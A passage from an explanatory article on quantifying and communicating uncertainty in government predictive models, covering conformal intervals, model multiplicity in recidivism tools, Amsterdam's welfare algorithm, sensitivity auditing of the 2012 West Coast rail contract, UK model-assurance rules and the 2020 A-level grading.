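where α is the share of misses the agency will accept, here 0.1. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model has large errors and therefore wide intervals. Since the analyst needs only predictions and outcomes, an agency can add intervals to a system whose workings it cannot inspect. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) applies the approach to forecasts of deaths in war.

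For a yes-or-no outcome, the method returns a set of possible answers. A set containing both "will reoffend" and "will not reoffend" means "don't know", an output that Gray's lending algorithm could not give.

The 90% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the selection of the 99 held-out cases. An office that happens to select easy cases will get intervals that are too narrow. The intervals will typically contain between 83% and 95% of new outcomes with 99 held-out cases, and between 88% and 92% with 999.

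The guarantee is also an average over people. In the simplest version, everyone's interval has the same width, which may be too narrow for people with irregular work histories and needlessly wide for everyone else. Analysts can make the width depend on how difficult a case looks, but this still doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for each person. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when people's characteristics vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage for each person in every possible population would produce intervals of infinite average length. The data contain nobody exactly like the new jobseeker, so analysts can't rule out that people exactly like her have very unusual outcomes.

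An analyst can guarantee 90% coverage within each of a few groups by sorting each group's errors separately. A group with fewer than nine held-out cases gets an infinitely wide interval, and a stable result requires many more than nine.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, tried this on a survey of 4,591 US adults, predicting answers to a five-point question about whether AI's impact would be positive or negative. With their strongest model, the standard method's sets contained the true answer for about 90% of people overall, but for only 87% of Black college graduates. Separate cut-offs raised the 87% to 92.5%. Rafe and Das still conclude that separate cut-offs are not a dependable fix, because the average gap between the best- and worst-covered of their 12 groups grew from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points. Much of that gap is probably due to chance,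 as the smallest groups had only about 30 people in each test. A bigger problem is that the sets contained more than three of the five answers on average, so they gave little information about what anyone thought.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

An agency could usually have chosen a different model that was just as accurate overall but gave some people different predictions. This *predictive multiplicity* arises from choices that often have no right answer, such as which variables to include or which random numbers to start training with. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) traces some of it to how people collect the data.

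To measure it, analysts train many models and keep those that are almost as accurate as the best, for example within one percentage point. They then compare the predictions for each person. If *r* out of *K* models flag someone, the probability that two different models chosen at random agree about that person is

agreement = 1 − 2*r*(*K* − *r*) / (*K*(*K* − 1))

With 78 models, agreement is 97% if a single model differs from the rest and 49% if they split evenly.

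Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, compared 78 possible replacements for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019. All the models agreed about nearly 70% of these people, but for the other 560 or more, the prediction would depend on which model the prison service chose. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold. The average agreement was 91%, far above the 55% that is possible when 78 models are each wrong a third of the time.

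Earlier studies, including some of COMPAS, often found more disagreement between models. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agreed more because all of them had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation and keeping error rates similar across groups. But similar error rates alone do not ensure agreement. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) found that models with the same accuracy and the same fairness between groups can still give widely different predictions for some individuals.

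When an official makes the final decision, the choice of model matters only if it changes what the official does. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested this in college admissions. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends measuring how much models disagree about each person, to show which predictions are unreliable. Disagreement between models is only part of the uncertainty. Inputs can also be uncertain, and analysts use sensitivity analysis to study the effect.

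The usual remedy is to combine several models by averaging their outputs or taking a majority vote. Suppose 60% of all equally accurate models would flag a particular person. One model picked at random flags her 60% of the time, a majority of 11 models flags her 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 flags her 98% of the time. Two agencies that each built 101 models would almost always treat her the same way. But if only half of all equally accurate models would flag someone, the majority is equally likely to go either way, however many models are combined. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) concludes that analysts using a fixed number of models need to identify the people whose results remain unstable.

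Combining models removes much of the arbitrariness in their predictions but leaves the errors they share. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that combinations of up to ten models gave fewer conflicting predictions and were more accurate on every dataset it tested. On a set of X-rays, however, the combinations were still consistently wrong about some cases.

Another option is to make no prediction when the models disagree too much. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) combines this with averaging. Somebody has to decide the cases left without a prediction, and Sargeant and colleagues warn that these cases may come disproportionately from under-represented groups.

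Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their ordinary single models, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Some of the benefit may come from correcting for a skew in the training data, in which about 55% of people had reoffended, compared with 29% of the test group. Raising the threshold on a single model might have changed the error rates similarly, though the choice of model would still have been arbitrary.

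### When the test data mislead

The Catalan training data contained too many reoffenders because nobody can count as a non-reoffender until five years after release. Amsterdam had a similar problem with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which had the label "investigation worthy". Under the old manual process, staff had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

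This is a case of distribution shift. If only the base rate has changed, an analyst can correct the probabilities with

corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of the true base rate ÷ odds of the training base rate)

where the odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which is odds of 1.27. Suppose that half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications deserved investigation. The corrected odds are then 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, a probability of about 9%.

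The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, so the city reweighted the training data until the difference nearly disappeared. The entry for Smart Check on algoritmes.overheid.nl, the Dutch register of government algorithms, listed this analysis of bias among the advantages of the new approach. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. It also flagged too many people overall, which a higher threshold could have fixed, but the change in bias was harder to deal with. The city shelved the model that November.

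Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues explain in *Bridging the gap* that a change in the mix of people is easier to handle than a change in how their characteristics relate to the outcome. The second kind can happen suddenly, as in the pandemic, or gradually, as people committing fraud learn what a model flags. Both kinds of change also invalidate conformal intervals, because the new cases no longer resemble the held-out ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe weighted versions for some kinds of change, but an analyst has to know or estimate how the population has changed. These problems are easy to find by testing a model on new data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models of kidney disease on a second set of patient records, and all five failed on both calibration and coverage.

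Agencies also tend to learn outcomes only for the people they investigated. Suppose staff investigate 1,000 out of 10,000 claims and find fraud in 200. The overall fraud rate could be as low as 2%, if all the uninvestigated claims are honest, or as high as 92%, if none of them are. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes the reverse problem in bail decisions, where nobody finds out whether a person detained before trial would have committed a crime or failed to appear in court if released.

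Analysts can fill such gaps if they make strong assumptions. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), they can get a single estimate if selection depended only on recorded information and chance, and every type of case had some chance of being selected. If a judge reacted to something unrecorded, such as the defendant's manner in court, analysts may be able to get only a range.

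A random sample works better. If the agency investigates 500 randomly chosen claims and finds fraud in 20, the fraud rate across all claims is probably between 2.6% and 6.1%. DWP can make this sort of estimate for advances because it refers some requests at random. Courts can't easily release defendants at random, so the calibration of bail tools will remain harder to check.

Even complete data on outcomes can mislead if the agency has acted on the predictions, as in the earlier example of extra teaching for students at risk of dropping out. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) explains that successful treatment can likewise make a well-calibrated medical model appear to overestimate risk.

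A calibration check also can't reveal that a model is predicting arrests instead of crimes. Suppose that 30% of the people released from prison in each of two districts commit another crime, but the police arrest 80% of these offenders in one district and 40% in the other. A model trained on arrests will estimate the risk at 24% in the first district and 12% in the second. The model may be perfectly calibrated against the arrest records, and every equally accurate model may give the same estimates, but these estimates are too low in both districts and twice as high in one as in the other, even though the true risk is the same.

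Singh and Castillo criticise tools such as COMPAS for using re-arrest as the outcome. They instead counted people who returned to prison to serve a new sentence, leaving out those whose new sentence was for a crime committed before their first term. They wrote a program that applied the legal rules to thousands of releases, and researchers at the Catalan justice department checked samples of its labels until they found no more mistakes. Amsterdam had no comparable rules, and the city admitted that its label "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation.

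A careful measure of reoffending can take years to collect. RisCanvi predicts what happens within five years of release, so the people in the 2019 test group could not all be classified until 2024. An agency that tracked reoffending for only one year could test its model on much more recent releases, but it would miss anyone who reoffended later. That may be a reasonable compromise in Catalonia, where most reoffenders commit their new crime within the first year.

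## Testing the assumptions behind a model

Calibration checks and conformal intervals need cases with known outcomes. A ministry forecasting the cost of a new benefit has none, so it has to assume how many people will qualify, how many of them will claim it and how much they will get. Its analysts can still find out how much the forecast depends on each assumption.

Analysts start with *uncertainty analysis*. They give each uncertain input a range and a probability distribution, run the model many times on values drawn from these distributions, and record the spread of the results. They then use *sensitivity analysis* to measure how much each input contributes to that spread.

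### Changing every input together

Suppose that the annual cost of the benefit is

cost = people eligible × share who claim × average award

and that each input is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range.

| | Central value | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People eligible | 1 million | 0.8 to 1.2 million | 35% |
| Share who claim | 60% | 45% to 75% | 55% |
| Average award | £1,000 | £900 to £1,100 | 9% |

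The central estimate is £600 million. When all three inputs vary, the standard deviation of the cost is £117 million. *Global sensitivity analysis* divides the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, among the inputs. For an input X and an output Y, the *first-order index* is

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

where E[Y|X] is the average output when the analyst fixes X at one value and lets everything else vary. For the share who claim, this average rises steadily from £450 million to £750 million, so its variance is 300²/12 = 7,500. The total variance is about 13,640, which gives an index of 0.55.

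If a pilot established the exact take-up, meaning the share of people who will claim, the variance would fall by 55% on average and the standard deviation would drop to about £78 million. Learning the exact average award would lower the standard deviation only to £112 million. The ministry should therefore spend its research money on estimating take-up.

The three indices add up to 99%. The other 1% comes from *interactions*, the effects that inputs have only in combination. An input's *total index* is its own effect plus its interactions with other inputs. The total index for the share who claim is 56%.

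These figures depend on the ranges the analysts chose. If they had thought that anywhere from 30% to 90% of people might claim, take-up would account for 82% of the variance. They also assumed that the inputs vary independently. But a recession could increase both the number of people eligible and the share who claim, which would make a very high cost more likely than in their analysis.

A common shortcut is to change one input at a time and leave the others at their central values. In the example, this produces costs between £450 million and £750 million, although the true extremes are £324 million and £990 million. Suppose the benefit office can process 800,000 claims a year. The highest number of eligible people would produce 720,000 claims, and the highest share of them who claim would produce 750,000, both within the office's capacity. If both inputs were at their highest, there would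 be 900,000 claims. About 5% of the possible combinations of inputs exceed the office's capacity, and none of them can be found by changing one input at a time.

The shortcut gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If analysts rescale every input to run from −1 to 1, the possible combinations of *k* inputs fill a cube. Changing one input at a time never leaves the ball that just fits inside this cube, and the ball's share of the cube is

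π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1))

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 79% with two inputs and 52% with three. With ten, it is π⁵ / (1,024 × 120), or about 0.25%.

Changing one input at a time does no harm if the effects of the inputs simply add up, because the combined effect is then the sum of the separate ones. It matters when inputs multiply one another or the system has a breaking point, as the benefit office does. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) reports that most sensitivity analyses in nutrition and public health economics change one factor at a time, even though the effects in these models probably don't simply add up.

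### One dataset, 1,261 results

Analysts also choose which variables to include and how to measure the outcome. *Many-analyst studies* examine these choices by giving many teams the same data and question. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the organisers could compare the teams' predictions with what happened to the children, but most policy questions have no known outcomes against which to check the teams' answers.

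*Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies* (Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a study by Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and others, in which 162 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams reported 1,261 results, ranging from a large negative effect to a large positive one. The organisers recorded the teams' methodological decisions, which explained only 5% of the variation in results. Many-analyst studies of racial prejudice and brain activity have also produced widely differing results.

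Saltelli and colleagues think the other 95% went unexplained because the organisers looked almost entirely at the effect of each decision by itself. Saltelli's team had a computer sample from 2.7 million possible models, defined by 14 choices. The estimated effects ranged from −2 to 4, compared with −0.57 to 1.30 among the human teams. The choice of countries accounted for about 23% of the variance and the choice of outcome measure for 7%. The remaining 70% came from interactions, mostly between three or more choices. Six of the choices, including whether to control for age or gender, made no difference.

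This explanation is plausible but indirect. The 70% comes from the computer's results rather than the teams', and the computer sampled evenly from all the combinations, including some that few researchers would defend. Still, a ministry that commissions a single team gets one of many possible results, and the usual margin of error doesn't reflect the others. The 73 teams worked about 3,138 hours. Saltelli and colleagues estimate that such a simulation takes a few days on a laptop, so a ministry could run one before deciding whether to hire more analysts.

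### Auditing the West Coast rail model

*Sensitivity auditing* extends sensitivity analysis, which takes the model's question as given, to the framing, assumptions and interests behind a model used for policy. Saltelli, Puy and Di Fiore (2024), in *Mathematical models*, argue that models need this auditing because they escape much of the usual scrutiny. Mathematics looks neutral, users know far less about a model than its developers do, and when a prediction fails, it is hard to tell whether the theory, the data or the code was at fault.

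A British rail contract shows what an audit might catch. In 2012 the Department for Transport held a competition to run trains between London and Glasgow for up to 15 years. An operator could promise the government large payments, take the early profits and then walk away. To prevent this, the department required each bidder's parent company to commit a loan that it could lose if the operator failed. Officials used a model to calculate the loan size that would keep the chance of default at 4.4%.

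DfT chose First Group in August, and Virgin, the existing operator, took legal action. While preparing its defence, DfT found errors in the model and in its handling of the competition, and cancelled the award in October. In UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

The government commissioned the Laidlaw Inquiry, led by the businessman Sam Laidlaw, which published enough detail for an outsider to apply the seven rules of sensitivity auditing to the model:

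1. *Check whether the mathematics is there to impress.* The model contained 500 economic scenarios, but all of them used the same assumption about how passenger revenue responds to the economy.
2. *Hunt for assumptions.* That assumption was an elasticity of 1.4, which means that a 1% fall in GDP cuts revenue by about 1.4%. DfT had told bidders it would use 1.8 when adjusting their revenue forecasts.
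3. *Look for understated or exaggerated uncertainty in the inputs.* Two editions of the industry's forecasting handbook supported different elasticities, but the model treated 1.4 as certain.
4. *Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.* An internal paper, probably from January 2012, warned that a higher elasticity would require loans that bidders were unlikely to be able to provide.
5. *Aim for transparency.* Senior officials knew they could not show bidders the model without risking a challenge, so they issued guidance with a one-page ready reckoner.
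6. *Do the right sums.* National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) found that DfT had designed the model for internal discussions about a different part of the contract. Staff also disagreed about what the loan was for.
7. *Run thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses.* The accountants Ernst & Young later tested an elasticity of 1.8 and found that, with the loans DfT had requested, the chance of default could be about 30%.

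In the worst calculation error, the model converted its inputs to 2010 prices and gave its answer in those prices, but officials read the answer as a cash figure. This understated the loans by nearly half.

An older notation called NUSAP might have exposed this. Lo Piano and colleagues trace it to Funtowicz and Ravetz, who introduced it in 1990 to show the quality of numbers used in politics. It adds four entries to every number. For the loan DfT requested from First, they might read:

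| | |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 190 |
| Unit | £ million, based on a figure in 2010 prices that officials read as cash |
| Spread | Not given; an elasticity of 1.8 would have doubled or tripled some of the loans |
| Assessment | Much too low to meet the 4.4% target |
| Pedigree | Weak: a reused model with no record of an audit, and a figure that a committee adjusted |

Anyone filling in the second row would have had to ask which year's prices the figure was in. A sensitivity analysis would have exposed the problem with the elasticity but not the one with prices, because every run would have contained the same mistake. No check on the model would have saved the competition, because the committee that set the loans also departed from DfT's published guidance and treated the two bidders inconsistently.

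### Where an audit should stop

The seven rules set no limit on how far an auditor should go in questioning a model's framing. She could start by asking whether a loan is the best protection against default, then whether 15-year contracts are sensible, and finally whether private companies should run trains at all. An opponent of a policy could also use the rules to cast doubt on any model that supports it. Saltelli, Puy and Di Fiore openly encourage activism about models, which will not reassure an official who wants a neutral auditor.

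Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing*, accept that one side in a dispute can use an audit to defend a model and the other can use it to attack the model. They see this as an advantage, because each side then has to deal with the other's evidence instead of dismissing it. They add that models already reflect the biases of the people who build them. If so, a model is not neutral when its framing goes unaudited, because the developers' choices remain in place.

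This is a good answer to the charge of partisanship, provided that both sides can afford an audit. It doesn't settle when an audit should stop. A practical rule would be to stop once no remaining assumption could plausibly change the decision. There is also little evidence that audits improve decisions. Lo Piano and colleagues present six case studies, but these build largely on the group's own earlier criticisms of the models and show only that an audit can find faults.

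### Making the checks routine

After the rail competition collapsed, Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, reviewed how departments check their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) gave special attention to *business-critical* models and led to the first edition of *The AQuA Book* in 2015. A model is business-critical if it drives major spending decisions, is essential to a department's plans, or could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage if it contained an error. The head of each department, as its accounting officer, is responsible for the quality of these models.

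The Government Analysis Function published a new edition in July 2025. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice that departments must follow unless they explain why they haven't. One of its firmest requirements is that different people do the analysis and check it, even for a quick calculation. The checker, called the *assurer*, must be more independent of the analyst when the work is more important or complex. For simpler, less important work, a close colleague may qualify.

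An analyst should also keep an *assumptions log*, which records each assumption, who made it and why, how reliable it is, and how it affects the result. Someone then has to sign off the log. In the rail model, an entry for the elasticity would have shown a named official the value of 1.4 and its effect on the loans.

The assurer reviews both verification, which checks the model against its specification, and validation, which checks it against its purpose. Verification includes running the code under extreme conditions and tracing how inputs become outputs, and could have caught the confusion over prices. Validation involves the people who will use the results, and could have established whether a model designed for internal discussions was fit to set the terms of a contract. *The AQuA Book* now lists the reuse of existing work as a reason for extra checks.

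For black-box models, the analyst and the official who commissions the work should first discuss whether such a model suits the problem. The analyst should then assess the training data, including that of any model bought ready-made, and normally keep some data back for a final test. When planning the work, the analyst should also consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and a date or threshold for retraining. Before anyone uses the model, a senior official, the *approver*, has to confirm that the team has dealt with the risks and ethical questions.

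Most of these rules are advice, and some only give permission. For example, analysts "may" test a black-box model in live use, although a live test would have exposed the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service's software. Central Digital and Data Office's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) describes a separate framework that also lets teams choose tests based on the type of system and its risks. Global sensitivity analysis can help with black-box models because it only requires someone to run the model, not to understand how it works. An assumptions log is harder to keep for a learned model, because many of the model's rules come from data and no analyst wrote them down.

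### Whether departments comply

In *Financial modelling in government* (2022), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, counted 962 business-critical models in 17 departments. It could not find any single body responsible for enforcing standards across government.

The auditors studied 12 models in four departments. Some did not meet their own department's standards, although officials had signed them off for use. Some had no log of data and assumptions. In every case at the Department for Work and Pensions, and in most at the tax authority and the Department for Education, the second reviewer worked in the same team as the modellers. Some of these reviewers took no part in building or running the model, but others did. Elsewhere, the auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two forecasting models that only the modelling teams had reviewed. The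 department corrected both errors before publishing its accounts.

Sensitivity analysis was usually basic, covering a few of the main assumptions. Analysts blamed slow software and a lack of time and of demand from the people who used the results. Some government bodies did better. The business department ran its model of the UK energy system under four scenarios for each option it proposed for a national emissions limit. The tax authority has a small team that independently reviews a sample of important models. The energy department now trains staff on a deliberately sabotaged model.

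Outsiders can check very few of the assumptions behind government models. The National Audit Office searched for public information on 75 models and found nothing about 45 of them. Departments had published details of the uncertainties for only four, and had not published any of the models.

Twelve case studies cannot represent 962 models, and the auditors did their fieldwork in 2021, before the new edition. But since then, departments have not consistently followed even a simple rule. The UK government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) said departments should list their business-critical models at least once a year. The Ministry of Defence (2025), which had more of these models than any other department in the 2021 survey, published a list in November 2025 but none in 2024.

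## Reporting uncertainty to ministers, officials and the public

In the earlier example, the central estimate of the new benefit's cost was £600 million, but the cost fell between about £450 million and £760 million in 80% of the model's runs. Suppose the analysts put this range in their report. An official then condenses the report to one page and keeps only the £600 million, and the minister repeats it in an interview. Listeners then cannot tell whether the forecast might be wrong by £10 million or by £150 million.

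Scores about people lose information in a similar way. If a fraud model flags every claim that scores above 0.56 and staff see only the flag, a claim that scored 0.57 looks the same to them as one that scored 0.95.

*Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, an interview study of the UK debate about minimum alcohol prices, found that many of those involved thought the uncertainty in the modelling had got lost. One academic complained that supporters of the policy in Scotland quoted numbers of lives saved as if they were certain. The academic wanted ministers at least to mention that the figure came from a model, but didn't expect them to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35".

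The Government Analysis Function requires analysts to describe the limitations of their work when they deliver it. It says that the commissioning official should understand and apply those limitations, and that decision-makers are responsible for asking whether the analysts have dealt with uncertainty properly. These rules work best when the analyst hands over the report, and are harder to enforce after several other people have shortened it.

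### Incredible certitude

The economist Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, uses the term *incredible certitude* for exact findings that rest on weak data or assumptions. He describes six practices that contribute to it:

- *Conventional certitude*: people generally accept a prediction as true, although it may not be.
- *Dueling certitudes*: studies with different assumptions make contradictory predictions.
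- *Conflating science and advocacy*: researchers choose assumptions that lead to the conclusion they want.
- *Wishful extrapolation*: researchers use untenable assumptions to apply a finding to other places, people or times.
- *Illogical certitude*: researchers draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from their evidence.
- *Media overreach*: journalists report a finding too early or exaggerate it.

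Manski's main example of conventional certitude is the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how proposed laws will affect the federal budget. In 2017 it predicted that a bill to repeal parts of Obamacare would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The CBO warned that the estimate was uncertain because it was hard to predict how states, insurers, employers and patients would respond, but it gave no range. He cites another economist, Alan Auerbach, who wrote that the true effect of a tax change could often be half or twice the official estimate. If the same was true of the health bill, the saving could have been between about $170 billion and $670 billion.

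Manski has collected explanations for why experts understate uncertainty. In 1963 Oskar Morgenstern suggested that statistical agencies overstated the quality of their figures because they feared losing funding. A former director of the Congressional Budget Office told Manski that Congress would be very unhappy to receive uncertain predictions. Consultants say that clients insist on a single number, and researchers get more attention for strong findings than for cautious ones. Since each of these people may be acting sensibly, appeals to honesty are unlikely to change much.

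A better argument for single figures is that if everyone in Congress accepts the same estimate, they can argue about the bill instead of the arithmetic. Manski takes this seriously but worries that the arrangement will collapse once some aggrieved group points out how fragile the estimates are. He proposes that the CBO publish a low and a high estimate, with a one-in-ten chance that the result falls below the low one and a one-in-ten chance that it falls above the high one. Congress could still use an agreed point within that range for its budget rules. This would keep most of the benefit of a common figure, and it would take the CBO little extra work if its staff already have a distribution of outcomes in mind, as its 2017 letter implied.

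### The A-level grades of 2020

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. In England, the exams regulator Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved in each subject and to rank the students. The teachers' generous estimates would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Ofqual therefore had the exam boards use a model to bring grades into line with earlier years.

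*Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, Ofqual's 2020 report, explains how the exam boards calculated grades. For each subject in each school, the boards predicted the share of students at each grade from the school's recent results, and adjusted it if the new students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous groups had. They then assigned grades in those proportions, following the teachers' ranking of the students. Ofqual considered the predictions too unreliable for very small groups, so groups of fewer than five students got their teachers' grades, and groups of five to 15 got a blend of the teachers' grades and the calculated ones.

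Suppose a school has 20 history students and the model predicts that 15% will get an A*, 30% an A, 35% a B and 20% a C. The top three students get an A*, those ranked fourth to ninth an A, those ranked tenth to sixteenth a B and the last four a C. Even if 45% is the correct long-run share of students with at least an A, the number will vary by chance from year to year. If the students' results are independent, it will be between 7 and 11 in about three years out of four. The model therefore gives a single grade to each of the students ranked eighth to eleventh, even though they could easily have earned either an A or a B.

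Ofqual tested the model on results from 2019. In 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, more than 90% of the predictions were within one grade of the student's real result. This measure counts a predicted B as a success if the student got an A, a B or a C, but a single grade can decide whether a student gets into a university. The test was also easier than the real task in one respect. Teachers had not ranked the 2019 students for this purpose, so Ofqual could not measure how much error their rankings would add.

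*Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) found that 39% of the A-level grades students received on 13 August were lower than their teachers' estimates and about 2% were higher. Its figures imply about 256,000 downgrades. About 68% of students had at least one, and 10.3% lost three or more grades in total across their subjects. Ofqual had pointed out that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the teacher's estimate, which is also correct but obscures most of the downgrades because they were by a single grade.

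After protests, Ofqual announced on 17 August 2020 that every student would get the higher of the grade their school had submitted and the grade the algorithm had calculated. Noden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know which was closer to the grade a student would have earned in an exam.

In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that the exam regulators in all four UK nations had been very confident that models could predict a single grade for each student, and had not fully communicated the uncertainty. It thought that more public discussion of the models' limits might have helped.

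Discussing the uncertainty would probably not have saved the grades, because a university that has asked for an A can't easily act on a result of "A or B". Ofqual could have made better use of the uncertainty before results day, for example by identifying students close to a boundary whose teachers had given them the higher grade, and asking someone to look at their work. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, there was little human review of individual results before their release, and the exam regulators relied on appeals to fix mistakes. The following January, the education secretary promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation fears that public bodies will now avoid models even where they would be useful.

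### How ranges and caveats affect trust

Officials often leave out uncertainty because they expect the public to lose confidence in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only the estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for unemployment. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

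On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between 4.52 and 4.31 could have been due to chance. The team then pooled the results of all four experiments. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Compared with no mention of uncertainty | Numeric range | Verbal statement |
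|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The researchers repeated the test in October 2019 on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (0.19 standard deviations) and had no detectable effect on trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist.

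Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the pandemic. They told participants that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

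These large experiments all found that showing a range does little damage to trust, but it is less clear that people understand the range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled its width, this did not clearly change how uncertain participants thought the number was. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, 2,309 people in the UK read estimates of current or future Covid-19 deaths, and those who saw a range thought the number was no more uncertain than those who saw no range did. Some readers may keep trusting a number because they ignore the range.

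Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, gave 543 people in the US and 452 in Norway a summary of a trial of whether wearing glasses protects against Covid-19. Between 21% and 36% of those who saw the margin of error, depending on the version and country, could pick the statement that matched it, compared with at most 4% of those who did not see it. People were also more likely to understand how uncertain the benefit was if they saw a plain-language explanation of how sure the researchers were. In the US, 37% of those who saw one understood correctly, compared with 21% of those who saw no explanation. In Norway the figures were 53% and 42%. The standard phrases that medical reviewers use to rate evidence helped in the US but not in Norway.

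Verbal caveats don't always reduce trust. In an experiment described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, students who read news articles about cancer research rated scientists as more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientists admitted the limits of their own studies. A likely reason these caveats didn't reduce trust is that they named specific limitations, such as a small sample, whereas "could be somewhat higher or lower" doesn't explain why the number might be wrong or by how much. An agency should therefore give the range and say in plain words what causes it. It shouldn't count on gaining trust by doing so, however. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* suggests that openness may increase trust, but Kerr and colleagues found no increase in either of their studies.

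### What "likely" means

When a press officer adds "estimated" to a figure, most readers don't see the figure as any less certain. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, people who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no more uncertain than people who read "116,000" did.

People disagree about how much uncertainty words such as "likely" convey. In 1951 US intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

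The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines the terms it uses for probability. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. But when the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the terms in 24 countries, readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers' interpretations were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the numbers appeared beside the words.

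The IPCC also has a separate scale for *confidence*, from very low to very high, which depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. A probability can't convey this by itself. Someone may give a 50% chance to a fair coin landing heads and a 50% chance to a new benefit exceeding its budget, but a month of research could completely change the second figure. A minister who knows this may pay for the research before deciding on the benefit.

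Combining the two scales may change what people do. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who saw both a numerical range and a statement of confidence made more cautious decisions. The paper extends the test to forecasts over time. Participants see a range, sometimes with a note that experts have high or low confidence in the forecast, and decide whether to switch off an electrical circuit. Turning off a safe circuit also has a downside, so more caution isn't always better.

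### Choosing a format

The right format depends on the decision. The office handling the new benefit can process 800,000 claims a year. Here are four ways to present the forecast for that benefit.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Single figure | The benefit will cost £600 million. |
| Range | There is an 80% chance that it will cost between £450 million and £760 million. |
| Frequency | In 5 out of 100 runs of the model, more people claim than the office can process. |
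| Scenario | If eligibility and take-up both reach the top of their ranges, 900,000 people will claim, at a cost of about £900 million. |

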